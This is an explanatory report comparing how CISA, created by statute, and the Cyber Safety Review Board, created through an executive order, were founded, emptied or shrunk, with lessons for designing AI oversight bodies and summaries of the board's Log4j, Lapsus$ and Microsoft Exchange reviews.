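# CISA and the Cyber Safety Review Board: a body created by law, a body created by executive order, and what they suggest for AI oversight

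## How federal bodies are created, funded and ended

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the main US agency for defending the government's civilian computer networks, and it helps operators of water systems, power grids and other critical infrastructure defend theirs. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) is a panel of officials and private experts set up to work out why major cyber incidents happened and recommend changes. Both belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress wrote CISA into law in November 2018, and President Joe Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021.

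As of December 2026, CISA still operates, though with fewer staff than it had two years ago. The Cyber Safety Review Board has no members. The acting secretary of homeland security dismissed the entire board by memo on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Donald Trump's second term. Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that DHS had still not announced replacements as of late November.

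Legal form, meaning the kind of legal act a body is based on, is the most obvious possible explanation for why a body survives or ends. That act can be a statute, an executive order, or a department head's use of the general power to organise the department. Each makes some ways of ending a body hard and others easy.

### Bodies that rest on a statute

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that takes effect because two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. According to *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, an agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, and the executive branch may not eliminate an agency that Congress established by statute, so abolishing one takes another statute.

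In 1973 President Richard Nixon tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, without an act of Congress. Congress had told the office to run its grant programmes until June 1975 and had funded them until the end of June 1973. Nixon announced that he would request no money for the following year, and the head of the office told grant recipients to start winding down before Congress had acted. A federal district court blocked the closure. It held that the power to run a programme does not include the power to discontinue it while a congressional mandate stands, and that the plan to end the office itself was unlawful without "contrary legislation". The ruling did not oblige Congress to keep funding the office, so the protection it gave was not permanent.

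There is little case law, as the Congressional Research Service acknowledges. People who want to challenge a reorganisation often struggle to show standing (an injury of their own that entitles them to sue), and Congress and the president tend to settle these disputes by bargaining. Presidents also once had a shortcut under a series of laws that let them submit reorganisation plans to Congress. They submitted more than 100 between 1932 and 1984, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* lists the Environmental Protection Agency among the results. That power has lapsed, though the statutory text has not been repealed.

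Federal law lets the DHS secretary create, merge, alter or discontinue units of the department 60 days after notifying Congress and explaining why. The secretary cannot abolish a unit that a statute established or requires, but may move units within the department. DHS moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from the airport security agency to the immigration enforcement agency in 2003 and back in 2005.

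Creating an agency by law does not by itself protect its staff. The president appoints the officers who lead agencies and can remove them without a vote in Congress. Managers below those officers can also cut staff without one. These cuts have a limit, because an agency may not ignore a duty that a statute imposes. Courts have ordered agencies to perform neglected duties, but such an order does not guarantee full staffing.

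An authorization law allows a body to exist and act, and a separate appropriation law gives it money, usually for one fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. The 2018 act that created CISA is an authorization, and the yearly spending act for DHS is an appropriation. A body needs both, which is why Lauren Zabierek, a former CISA official, told Hanson she hoped Congress would "authorize" the review board "and appropriate funding for it".

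A president can propose an agency's yearly budget, but the proposal has no force until Congress enacts it. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut CISA by $385 million and about 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Once Congress has given money to a specific body for a specific purpose, the executive branch generally may not transfer it to another body without new legislation. Officials also may not spend more than Congress appropriated.

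### Bodies that rest on an executive order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. No statute defines the term. An order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, explains that an order stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office. Any successor can revoke it immediately with a new order, without consulting the other branches.

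Labour policy shows how quickly executive orders can be reversed. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Each change of party reversed the policy within weeks of the inauguration, without any action by Congress.

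Congress can take an order out of this cycle by codifying it, which means writing its terms into statute. It did so with a set of sanctions on Russia, which a president can now end only by the procedure in the law. Congress can also repeal an order that rests on delegated power, but it rarely does. Richards points out that a president who agrees with the repeal can revoke the order himself, and one who disagrees will veto the bill.

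A body created by executive order can be emptied without changing the order, because whoever appoints the members can dismiss them. In January 2025, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, issued a memo that ended memberships but did not revoke Biden's order, which a department head has no power to do.

A body that a president creates alone also faces limits on its funding. Under the U.S. Code, an agency more than a year old may not pay its expenses out of generally available funds unless Congress has specifically appropriated money for it or specifically authorized it. Congress first enacted the rule in 1944, expressly mentioning agencies that presidents had created by order. The rule also stops other agencies from paying for substantially the same work on its behalf. CISA was responsible for managing, supporting and funding the CSRB, MeriTalk reported. DHS's standing legal power to run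 advisory panels probably satisfied the rule, but the arrangement left the board dependent on an agency budget over which its members had no say. Congress can also bar spending on such a body, as it has for years with a legal unit in the federal personnel office that Franklin Roosevelt provided for in a 1943 order.

### Bodies that rest on a department head's power

Under the third route, a department head sets up an office without a new law or a president's signature. A general law known as the housekeeping statute lets department heads make rules for running their departments and distributing work. Combined with the power to delegate tasks to subordinates, this is enough to create an office. In 1977 the secretary of health, education and welfare created an Office of Human Development Services this way, and the Comptroller General, who heads the auditing arm of Congress, reviewed the move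 and accepted it.

A body that a secretary sets up by directive can hold real power. One labour secretary created an Administrative Review Board and gave it the final word, on the secretary's behalf, in appeals over the treatment of whistleblowers. No statute had created the board, but a federal appeals court found that the secretary had "ample authority" to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, the same secretary or a later one can close such a body by directive, and at DHS the only extra step for an organisational unit is the 60-day notice to Congress.

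| The body rests on | To abolish it | To empty it | To cut its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute | Congress, by a new statute: a majority of each house and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | The president or department managers, by dismissal letter or memo: no vote | Congress, by the yearly appropriation act: same votes as any statute |
| An executive order | The president, by a new order: no vote | The official who appoints the members, by memo: no vote | The department that pays, by a budget decision: no vote. Congress can also ban the spending by statute |
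| A department head's power | The department head, by a directive: no vote | The department head, by memo: no vote | The department head, by a budget decision: no vote. Congress can also ban the spending by statute |

Only two of the nine cells, the left and right ones in the top row, require winning a vote.

### Members, deadlines and powers

The weakness of that middle column matters most for advisory committees. These are panels, often with outside members, that advise an agency but cannot compel anyone to act. Congress created one of them, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, in a defence act for fiscal 2021. The committee lost its members on the same day as the CSRB, because Huffman's memo ended every advisory committee membership in the department.

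Nine days later Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), protested in a letter to the new secretary, Kristi Noem. He attached a list of 35 DHS committees and their legal bases. Congress had created 20 of them, ten rested on the department's own authority, four rested on presidential orders, and he classed one as "Authorized by Law". The memo did not distinguish between them. The 20 created by Congress had a stronger case for being restored, because Peters could argue that the law required their work and that delay would hold it up. For the CSRB, he could argue only that its work was important.

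Some federal bodies end automatically under a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or a body on a set date unless someone renews it. Congress once gave DHS a science and technology advisory committee and wrote into the U.S. Code that it "shall terminate on December 31, 2008". A committee of the same name is on Peters's list in 2025, now established under the secretary's general power, so the department seems to have revived on its own authority a committee that Congress had let expire. Under the U.S. Code, a committee that the DHS secretary establishes ends after two years unless the secretary extends it in writing, for at most two years at a time.

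Subpoena power is the legal power to demand documents or testimony, which courts can enforce. The CSRB never had it and relied on what it called "voluntary cooperation" from the companies it reviewed. A permanent body can also lack this power, since any founding act sets out permanence and powers in separate clauses.

The president nominates people for the most senior federal posts, and the Senate confirms or rejects them by majority vote. The director of CISA is one of these posts, and it had no confirmed holder for the first two years of the administration, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. Trump's nominee in November 2026 was Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data-analysis company Palantir. After his hearing, Democrat Ron Wyden and Republican Thom Tillis planned to place holds on him, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Wyden,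 Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*. A hold is a senator's notice that he will object to a quick vote. Confirmation gives Congress a say over who leads a body, but it can also leave the post open for years.

### Abolished, emptied or shrunk

Press accounts of the January 2025 memo barely distinguished between these outcomes. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* treated the board as finished. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* was closer to the legal facts after its editors corrected it.

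A body is abolished when its legal basis is gone, and bringing it back takes a new founding act. Among the DHS panels, the one that came closest to abolition is the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which was based on Biden's executive order on AI safety. The Trump administration dismissed its members along with those of the other panels and separately revoked the order.

A body is emptied when its legal basis remains but nobody holds its seats, as has happened to the CSRB. In May 2025, four Democratic senators wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem asking her to restore the board (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). They wrote to her because a secretary could appoint new members without waiting for Congress. Until the seats are filled, the board produces no reports, just as if it had been abolished.

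A body shrinks when it keeps its legal basis and some of its people but loses operating capacity, meaning the staff, money, leadership and access it needs to do its work. CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than in January 2025, according to figures MeriTalk reported from LoSapio's hearing. A body can also regain capacity without a new authorization. On 25 November a White House official said that CISA was dropping its hiring limits and planned to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and then at least 400 more, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). This is a White House plan reported in a friendly outlet, and it is not yet clear how many people will join.

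### Why designers of AI oversight look at this pair

People who design public bodies for AI also have to choose between a statute and an executive order, whether the body will test models or review incidents. A testing body measures what AI models can do and how safe they are. The existing federal one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, has no statute of its own. An incident review body establishes why a serious failure happened, without assigning legal fault, and the CSRB is the closest recent American model for one in computing. The comparison between CISA and the CSRB is unusually close because they shared a department and a subject and went through the same hostile change of administration, although an operating agency and an advisory panel differ in much besides legal form. Interest rose in November 2026 after outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation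 Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency within six days, and no federal agency published a single account covering all of them. Hanson cautions that none of the board's three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage, so nobody can know whether it would have reviewed these. Two bills introduced in 2026 would create a successor to the board by statute, with a remit that includes AI. Both are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January.

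## 2007 to 2018: a cybersecurity directorate becomes an agency by law

CISA's predecessor was a DHS unit called the National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD). In October 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed a law to strengthen the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the disaster-relief agency within DHS. The law moved most of the department's Preparedness Directorate into FEMA, but not its offices for infrastructure protection, cybersecurity and emergency telecommunications, or the post of the under secretary who had run the directorate. In early 2007, DHS assembled NPPD from what remained.

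DHS described the legal steps in a letter to the House Homeland Security Committee, *Implementation of the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006* (2007). The 2006 law had settled the core of the new directorate. For the rest, DHS used section 872 of the Homeland Security Act, which allows the secretary to reorganise the department on 60 days' notice. It set up a risk-analysis office, expanded and renamed an office for relations with state and local governments, and moved in US-VISIT, a programme that held biometric records of foreign visitors. DHS gave notice on 18 January 2007, and the changes took effect on 31 March.

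A statute required an under secretary for this field and an Office of Infrastructure Protection, but no statute established NPPD as a whole. A later secretary could therefore have split NPPD up or renamed it again, as long as the units Congress required remained somewhere in the department.

Later in 2007 Congress barred DHS from spending money on section 872 reorganisations, and it repeated the ban almost every year afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HSA@20 Episode Companion* (2023). In a year when the ban applies, the secretary needs explicit permission from Congress to reorganise under section 872, rather than just 60 days' notice.

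### Why officials and Congress wanted a statute

In 2015 Suzanne Spaulding, the under secretary who ran NPPD, planned to regroup it into three operating units and rename it. The House Homeland Security Committee learned of the plan from leaked press reports. On 6 October the House unanimously passed a bill to forbid any reorganisation of NPPD without congressional approval, and the next day Spaulding testified before a subcommittee. Its chairman, John Ratcliffe, complained in the hearing record that DHS had meant to act "unilaterally" (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2016). He wanted Congress to write an authorization law for NPPD instead. Spaulding agreed that her plan needed legislation.

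Control over the department was one reason for a statute. Officials gave several others, the first of which concerned NPPD's mission. At the hearing, Cedric Richmond, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, listed chemical plants, pipelines, refineries, ports and cybersecurity among NPPD's concerns and said that some might see no single mission in them. NPPD also ran the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings. Christopher Krebs, who led NPPD from 2017, described the directorate of 2007 as "almost like an island of misfit toys" in GovernmentCIO Media's *Homeland Security Restructures to Face Evolving Cybersecurity Landscape*. DHS had created NPPD as a headquarters unit, but by 2015 it was running a round-the-clock cyber operations centre and sending advisers and inspectors across the country.

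NPPD's name was another problem. It "tells you nothing about what we do", Spaulding said in Federal Times' *Undersecretary Spaulding on why NPPD needs a new name*. Krebs joked that it sounded like a Soviet intelligence agency, and offered five dollars to anyone in his audience who could say what the initials meant. According to Federal Times' *How a name change could boost election security* (2018), he also said the name was one reason NPPD struggled to work with election officials.

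NPPD depended on voluntary cooperation, because private companies own most critical infrastructure and state and local officials run elections. An operator who did not recognise the directorate had little reason to respond to it. DHS officials also did not know whom to contact when the department received intelligence about Russian activity against state election systems in 2016, and took "a while" to find out, Krebs told GovernmentCIO Media. He added that nobody at the department had known of the Election Assistance Commission, the federal body for election administration.

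Chris Currie of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, told the 2015 hearing that NPPD suffered from low morale and had trouble attracting cybersecurity specialists. In 2017, NPPD's leadership argued to lawmakers that a new name would help it hire technical staff (FCW, *DHS still pushing to rename cyber shop*, 2017). This was a prediction by officials who wanted the change, and a name alone could not fix pay or hiring rules.

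The House Committee on Homeland Security repeated the arguments about recruitment and trust in its report on the bill, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017). The committee also aimed to codify NPPD's existing work and to give Congress a means of overseeing it, neither of which a change of name could achieve.

### What Congress wrote into law

Congress created CISA through the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, Public Law 115-278. The Act added Title XXII to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the law that founded DHS. Much of that title is older law that Congress moved and renumbered, including provisions on the cyber operations centre and on detecting intrusions into federal networks.

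Under the central provision, NPPD "shall be known as" the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from the day of signing. Any mention of NPPD in a law, regulation or other federal document counts as a mention of CISA, so existing powers and duties carried over without a gap.

A director heads the agency and reports to the secretary of homeland security. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, as he had the under secretary. Congress let the serving under secretary continue as director, so Krebs, whom the Senate had confirmed earlier in 2018, did not need a second vote. The Act has eleven duties for the director:

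1. lead the agency's cybersecurity and infrastructure security programmes, including help to victims of cyber incidents;
2. coordinate with other federal bodies and with outside ones, including international ones;
3. carry out the secretary's responsibilities for securing federal information systems;
4. coordinate a national effort to protect critical infrastructure;
5. give infrastructure operators analysis and technical help when they ask for it;
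6. work with the federal agencies responsible for particular sectors;
7. keep the agency's own divisions consulting one another;
8. produce strategic plans and risk assessments;
9. carry out emergency communications responsibilities;
10. conduct outreach to the agency's partners;
11. perform other duties that a law prescribes or the secretary delegates.

Five of the eleven duties (2, 4, 6, 7 and 10) are to coordinate, consult or reach out. Duties 3 and 5 come closest to hands-on defence, though 5 applies only on request.

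CISA must have a Cybersecurity Division, an Infrastructure Security Division and an Emergency Communications Division, each under an assistant director. The president appoints the heads of the first two without a Senate vote. Congress also required a privacy officer and listed 17 responsibilities of the secretary in this field, including preparing a national plan for securing critical infrastructure and running a chemical-plant security programme.

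Some of the units that fit poorly in the directorate left. Congress transferred the biometric identity office, the successor to US-VISIT, to the department's management arm. It gave the secretary 90 days after a GAO review to decide where the Federal Protective Service belonged.

Two short sections near the end of the Act limit its effect. Section 5 bars any reading of the Act that gives the secretary new programmatic, regulatory or enforcement powers, or that takes powers from other agencies. Section 6 authorizes no additional money. In a letter to industry and state partners on signing day, *Passage of Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Legislation* (2018), Krebs wrote that the law "transforms NPPD into a new operational agency", but the legal change was narrower. CISA began with the powers and funds NPPD had held, minus those of the units that Congress moved out. The main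 gain was permanence, since a secretary could no longer abolish the agency or eliminate its three divisions by merging them.

### What the Act leaves open

Congress required the secretary to provide "a staff of analysts having appropriate expertise and experience" but set no minimum number of analysts and no budget.

Congress also did not rank the eleven duties or say how to divide staff among them, though the director must write strategic plans. The secretary may move functions between the cybersecurity and infrastructure divisions after certifying to Congress that the move is necessary, briefing its committees and making the decision public 60 days ahead.

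The hardest gap to close is that the Act doesn't specify how vigorously CISA must perform its duties. Several duties apply "as appropriate" or "upon request", and the director must maintain "active and frequent" collaboration with other agencies, with no measure of frequency. Courts can intervene when an agency neglects a duty, but they would probably struggle to find that CISA was performing one of these too weakly, because the Act provides almost no standard for judging performance. The Act does set deadlines for briefings and reports to Congress on coordination, staffing and facilities, but all of the director's deadlines fell within a year of signing.

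Congress had already given FEMA stronger protection in the 2006 law. According to GAO's summary, that law bars the secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's authorities, functions or capability to perform them without new legislation. Congress also exempted FEMA from section 872 and required DHS to keep the Coast Guard and the Secret Service as distinct entities. The 2018 Act contains no comparable guarantee of CISA's capability. If a secretary halved CISA's capacity, a critic would have to show that a specific duty had gone undone, whereas the same cut at FEMA would be explicitly prohibited.

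### Sixteen months in Congress

Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, introduced the bill on 24 July 2017. His ten co-sponsors included two Democrats, Richmond and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat. According to MeriTalk, McCaul said the bill authorized NPPD "for the first time". The committee approved it by voice vote on 26 July. The committee had held several hearings on NPPD and cybersecurity in the preceding years, but none on the bill itself.

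The House referred the bill to four committees, which made jurisdiction an early complication. It passed the bill on 11 December 2017, unanimously according to Ripon Advance's *McCaul’s homeland cybersecurity bill unanimously passes House*. The Senate passed an amended version almost ten months later, on 3 October 2018. The delay had little to do with the bill's merits. FCW's *DHS cyber shop continues to push rebrand* (2018) called the bill a "legislative challenge" despite broad support. The House accepted the amendments on 13 November, and President Trump signed the bill on 16 November.

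Trump's second administration later shrank the agency he created by signing the Act, but in 2018 the bill contained little for him or anyone else to oppose. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, judged that the bill's effect on the federal budget would be "negligible" because it imposed no new operating requirements. Other agencies kept their powers, and the officials in charge of NPPD kept their jobs. Trump's homeland security secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, urged the Senate to pass the bill, and Krebs campaigned for it in public. The lack of new money and powers probably helped the Act pass, but it also left later budgets and secretaries to determine CISA's size.

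### The first director's dismissal

Trump fired Krebs on 17 November 2020, two years and a day after signing the Act. KrebsOnSecurity, a news site whose author is not related to Krebs, reported that Trump announced the firing on Twitter, two weeks after losing an election that he baselessly claimed was stolen through widespread fraud. Five days before the firing, CISA had published a joint statement in which election officials and industry representatives called the election the most secure in American history.

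Congress had not given the director a fixed term or protection against dismissal without cause. Brandon Wales, the agency's senior career official, served as acting director until the Senate confirmed Jen Easterly in July 2021.

This was a mild test of the statute, because Trump had nine weeks left in office and removed the director without trying to dismantle the agency. NPPD would probably also have survived the removal of its head, an under secretary appointed by the president.

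### Powers that Congress added up to 2022

Congress used later laws to give CISA specific powers:

- In the defence act for fiscal 2021, which Congress enacted in January 2021 over Trump's veto on unrelated grounds, it let CISA subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable critical infrastructure systems, so that the agency can warn them.
- The same act allowed CISA to search federal civilian networks for intruders without first asking the agency that runs them.
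- It also created an office in CISA to plan cyber defence jointly with companies and other agencies, and required CISA to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator for each state.
- In the infrastructure act of November 2021, Congress set up a fund that CISA can draw on when the secretary declares a significant cyber incident, and gave the agency a part in running a $1 billion grant programme for state and local cybersecurity.
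- In the defence act for fiscal 2022, it authorized CyberSentry, a programme through which CISA monitors the networks of infrastructure operators that volunteer.
- In March 2022 it required critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents to CISA, under rules that the agency first had to write.

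## 2021 to 2024: a cyber review board created by executive order and its three reports

In December 2020 security researchers discovered that Russian state hackers had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds, and had used it to enter federal agencies. President Biden responded on 12 May 2021 with Executive Order 14028 on federal cybersecurity. Section 5 of the order called for a board to study such incidents.

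Biden's 2021 executive order directed the secretary of homeland security to establish the board. Accounts often say that the order itself created it, a shorthand that dates to the day of signing, when the White House's *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) said the order "establishes" a review board. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas chartered the board on 21 September 2021, according to DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022). DHS published that notice in early February 2022, and the members first met on 25 February. They had finished three reports and were working on a fourth review, of the Chinese intrusions known as Salt Typhoon into telephone companies, when DHS dismissed them.

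### The legal basis and the design

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act allows the secretary to set up advisory committees and appoint their members. Biden's executive order directed the secretary to use that power, so the board depended on both the order and the secretary's authority. The president could revoke the order, but the secretary controlled the board's charter, membership and renewals.

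Section 871 requires renewals, but the order only loosely bound the secretary to make them. Under the order, unless the president directed otherwise, the secretary "shall extend" the board every two years "as the Secretary of Homeland Security deems appropriate". The last phrase leaves the secretary a choice, so one who let the board expire could have claimed to be following the order. DHS must have renewed the board at least once, because the members finished their third report more than two years after both the charter and the first meeting.

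The order required the board to include representatives from the Defense Department, the Justice Department, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, along with people from private cybersecurity or software companies. The charter capped the board at 20 members, appointed by the CISA director in coordination with the DHS under secretary for policy. DHS started with 15, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Robert Silvers, the under secretary, became chair for two years, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, became his deputy. The order required one of those two posts to go to an official and the other to someone from industry. Joyce (2022), in *Inagural CSRB Study*, described the membership as half senior officials and half private experts. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists the national cyber director, CISA's own head of cybersecurity and Dmitri Alperovitch,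 a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, among the 15.

The members could not choose which incidents to review. The secretary had to convene them after any incident serious enough for agencies to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team that coordinates the federal response. The secretary, or the president acting through the national security adviser, could also convene them at any other time. In practice, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, commissioned the first review, and Mayorkas announced the third.

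Under the charter CISA was to provide five full-time employees, but the board did not have them during its first review.

Mayorkas exempted the board from the general law on advisory committees because its members would handle sensitive material. That law usually requires open meetings and public records. A section of the U.S. Code still requires a secretary who grants such an exemption to publish a notice of the committee's purpose and membership. The same section eases the conflict-of-interest rules for outside members who serve as special government employees, meaning temporary or part-time officials. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, but these members can receive a waiver if the official who appoints them certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

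The charter limited the board to "an advisory capacity only". The board could not fine a company, order a fix or demand a document. Its advice went to the secretary, who had to pass it to the president. Biden could not have given the board subpoena power over private companies, because that requires a statute.

### What an order offered that a bill did not

The main advantage of creating the board by executive order was speed. Biden signed the order about five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds breach. The CISA Act had taken 16 months from introduction to signature, even though hardly anyone opposed it. The board published its first report 14 months after the order, when a bill introduced on the day Biden signed and moving at the pace of the CISA Act would still have been in Congress.

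A president can also direct several departments at once. Section 5 of the order put the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the NSA on a DHS board without congressional committees having to negotiate jurisdiction.

DHS took four months to charter the board and five more to announce and convene it, which used up much of the time saved by creating it through an order rather than a law. The CISA Act was slower to pass but took effect the day Trump signed it, because NPPD already had staff and money.

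Biden treated the board's design as provisional. Within 30 days of the first review, the secretary had to send him recommendations on eight subjects, including gaps in the board's authority, its budget, the types of incident it should review, and how to secure companies' cooperation. By March 2024, GAO counted six of the requirements in section 5 of the order as fully complete and one as partially complete.

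In a report on how it had handled its first case, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) asked Congress for what an executive order could not supply. It wanted Congress to establish it in law, provide steady appropriations, protect the confidentiality of what companies told it and grant it limited subpoena power. DHS sent Congress a proposal in March 2023.

### SolarWinds gives way to Log4j

The order required the board's first review to cover the events that led agencies to form a coordination group in December 2020, which meant SolarWinds. The board had 90 days from its establishment to produce recommendations. Counted from the charter, that period ended in December 2021, two months before the members first met. Also in December 2021, a serious flaw became public in Log4j, free software that records what other programs are doing. The board reviewed Log4j first and never published a review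 of SolarWinds.

Silvers and Adkins argued for reviewing Log4j in the opening message of the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). They wrote that developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, so a flaw in it could affect organisations all over the world, and that the danger had not passed. In its October 2022 report, the board added that the executive order let the secretary and the CISA director assign it specific events or, "as in this case, critical vulnerabilities". These are good reasons to study Log4j, but they do not explain why SolarWinds had to be dropped, and neither text mentions it.

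The change from SolarWinds to Log4j can be criticised for two reasons. The public never got the board's account of the breach that had prompted Biden to order its creation, and Log4j was a much easier test. The board itself called the Log4j review "easy" in terms of cooperation, because the flaw was in open-source software and few of the organisations involved were under investigation. Reviewing SolarWinds would have meant questioning a supplier with a great deal to lose and examining federal agencies whose colleagues sat on the board. The board's published reasons contain no evidence that officials wanted to avoid this.

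The episode also shows that a presidential instruction can have little force once the administration that issued it prefers something else. A president may waive his own order, and outsiders have few ways to enforce it. If Congress had put the same instruction in a statute, its committees could at least have accused DHS of breaking the law.

### Log4j, July 2022

Log4j 2 contained a feature that let an attacker take control of many of the systems running it. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Someone else disclosed it publicly before Apache had released a fix, and defenders then had to secure every affected system before attackers reached it. Nobody had a list of where Log4j was in use. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

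The board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals through interviews and written requests. Its report is dated 11 July 2022, 136 days after its first meeting, although the order allowed only 90 days. The members acknowledged that they had not reached every sector in the time available, including medical devices and home networking equipment.

The board's most widely noticed finding was that Log4j had become an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in some systems for perhaps a decade or longer. The board also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. It was somewhat cautious about this, because no authoritative source tracked such attacks and many organisations did not collect the data. It attributed part of the problem to the lack of money and help for the volunteers who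 maintain open-source software. The report ends with 19 recommendations, ranging from keeping an accurate inventory of software to studying what incentives would lead companies to build it securely.

Most organisations cooperated, though some refused all or part of the board's requests. China's government was the clearest example of the limits of voluntary requests. Press reports claimed that Beijing had punished Alibaba for reporting the Log4j flaw to Apache before telling the authorities. China's industry ministry sent the board a statement about Log4j but did not answer its question about any sanction, and an American subpoena would hardly have helped.

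The effects of the Log4j report are harder to measure. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024) lists three developments under the report's heading. In March 2023 the White House recommended making software manufacturers responsible for insecure products. In September CISA published a roadmap for using open-source software securely in government. In December the internet company Cloudflare reported that attackers were still targeting Log4j heavily. Cloudflare's finding supports a prediction and is not a response to a recommendation. The other two developments fit the board's advice, but the list includes no evidence that the advice caused them.

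### Lapsus$, August 2023

The second review covered Lapsus$ and related hacking groups. Lapsus$ broke into companies and often used its access to one victim to reach others. The board again had no power to make anyone answer its questions. Its main finding was that the hackers succeeded with fairly simple methods. They tricked people into giving them access and got around weaker forms of multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent by text message in addition to a password.

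The board made ten recommendations. One was for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, to act against SIM-swap fraud. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to another device, and can then receive the victim's login codes. The FCC adopted rules against this in November 2023, and its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, cited the board's recommendation. Her citation is the best evidence of influence for any of the developments the board listed for its first two reports.

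The same list includes a White House proposal that would require federal contractors to report incidents quickly to CISA and give the FBI access, and guidance from CISA and the NSA on secure login technology. In September 2023, a month after the report, attackers used similar methods against two large casino companies, Caesars and MGM. The board took this as confirmation that its advice was timely, but it also meant that both companies had remained vulnerable to methods the board had just described.

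### Microsoft, April 2024

The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review examined a state-linked espionage group and one of the world's largest technology companies. The board had anticipated the difficulty of such a review in October 2022, when it warned that an organisation at the centre of an incident might have an incentive not to share what it knew.

In May and June 2023 a group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

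The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs in detail how the hacking group Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes. When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that proves the user has already logged in. The provider signs each token with a secret key, and its services accept tokens with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could forge tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, the mailboxes of companies and government departments also accepted tokens signed with it. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to almost any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

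The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed. The company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.

The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, through a rule called "Big Yellow Taxi" that its security staff had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who bought a premium licence. The Commerce Department lacked the licence, and when it asked for records of activity in its mailboxes, Microsoft could not supply the full history because it had never collected the data.

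The board interviewed 20 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, the victims, the FBI and all the major American cloud providers. Its report is dated 20 March 2024, more than seven months after Mayorkas announced the review on 11 August 2023. After Log4j, the board had suggested a target of 120 days. DHS released the report on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

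The members concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. They gave seven grounds for the judgement on culture:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It did not detect the loss of its key and depended on a customer to notice something wrong.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
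4. In 2021 it let an employee from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network.
5. It left an inaccurate public account of the incident uncorrected for months.
6. In a separate incident disclosed in January 2024, Russian intelligence hackers reached its corporate email, source code and internal systems.
7. So many essential services depend on its products that it must meet the highest standards.

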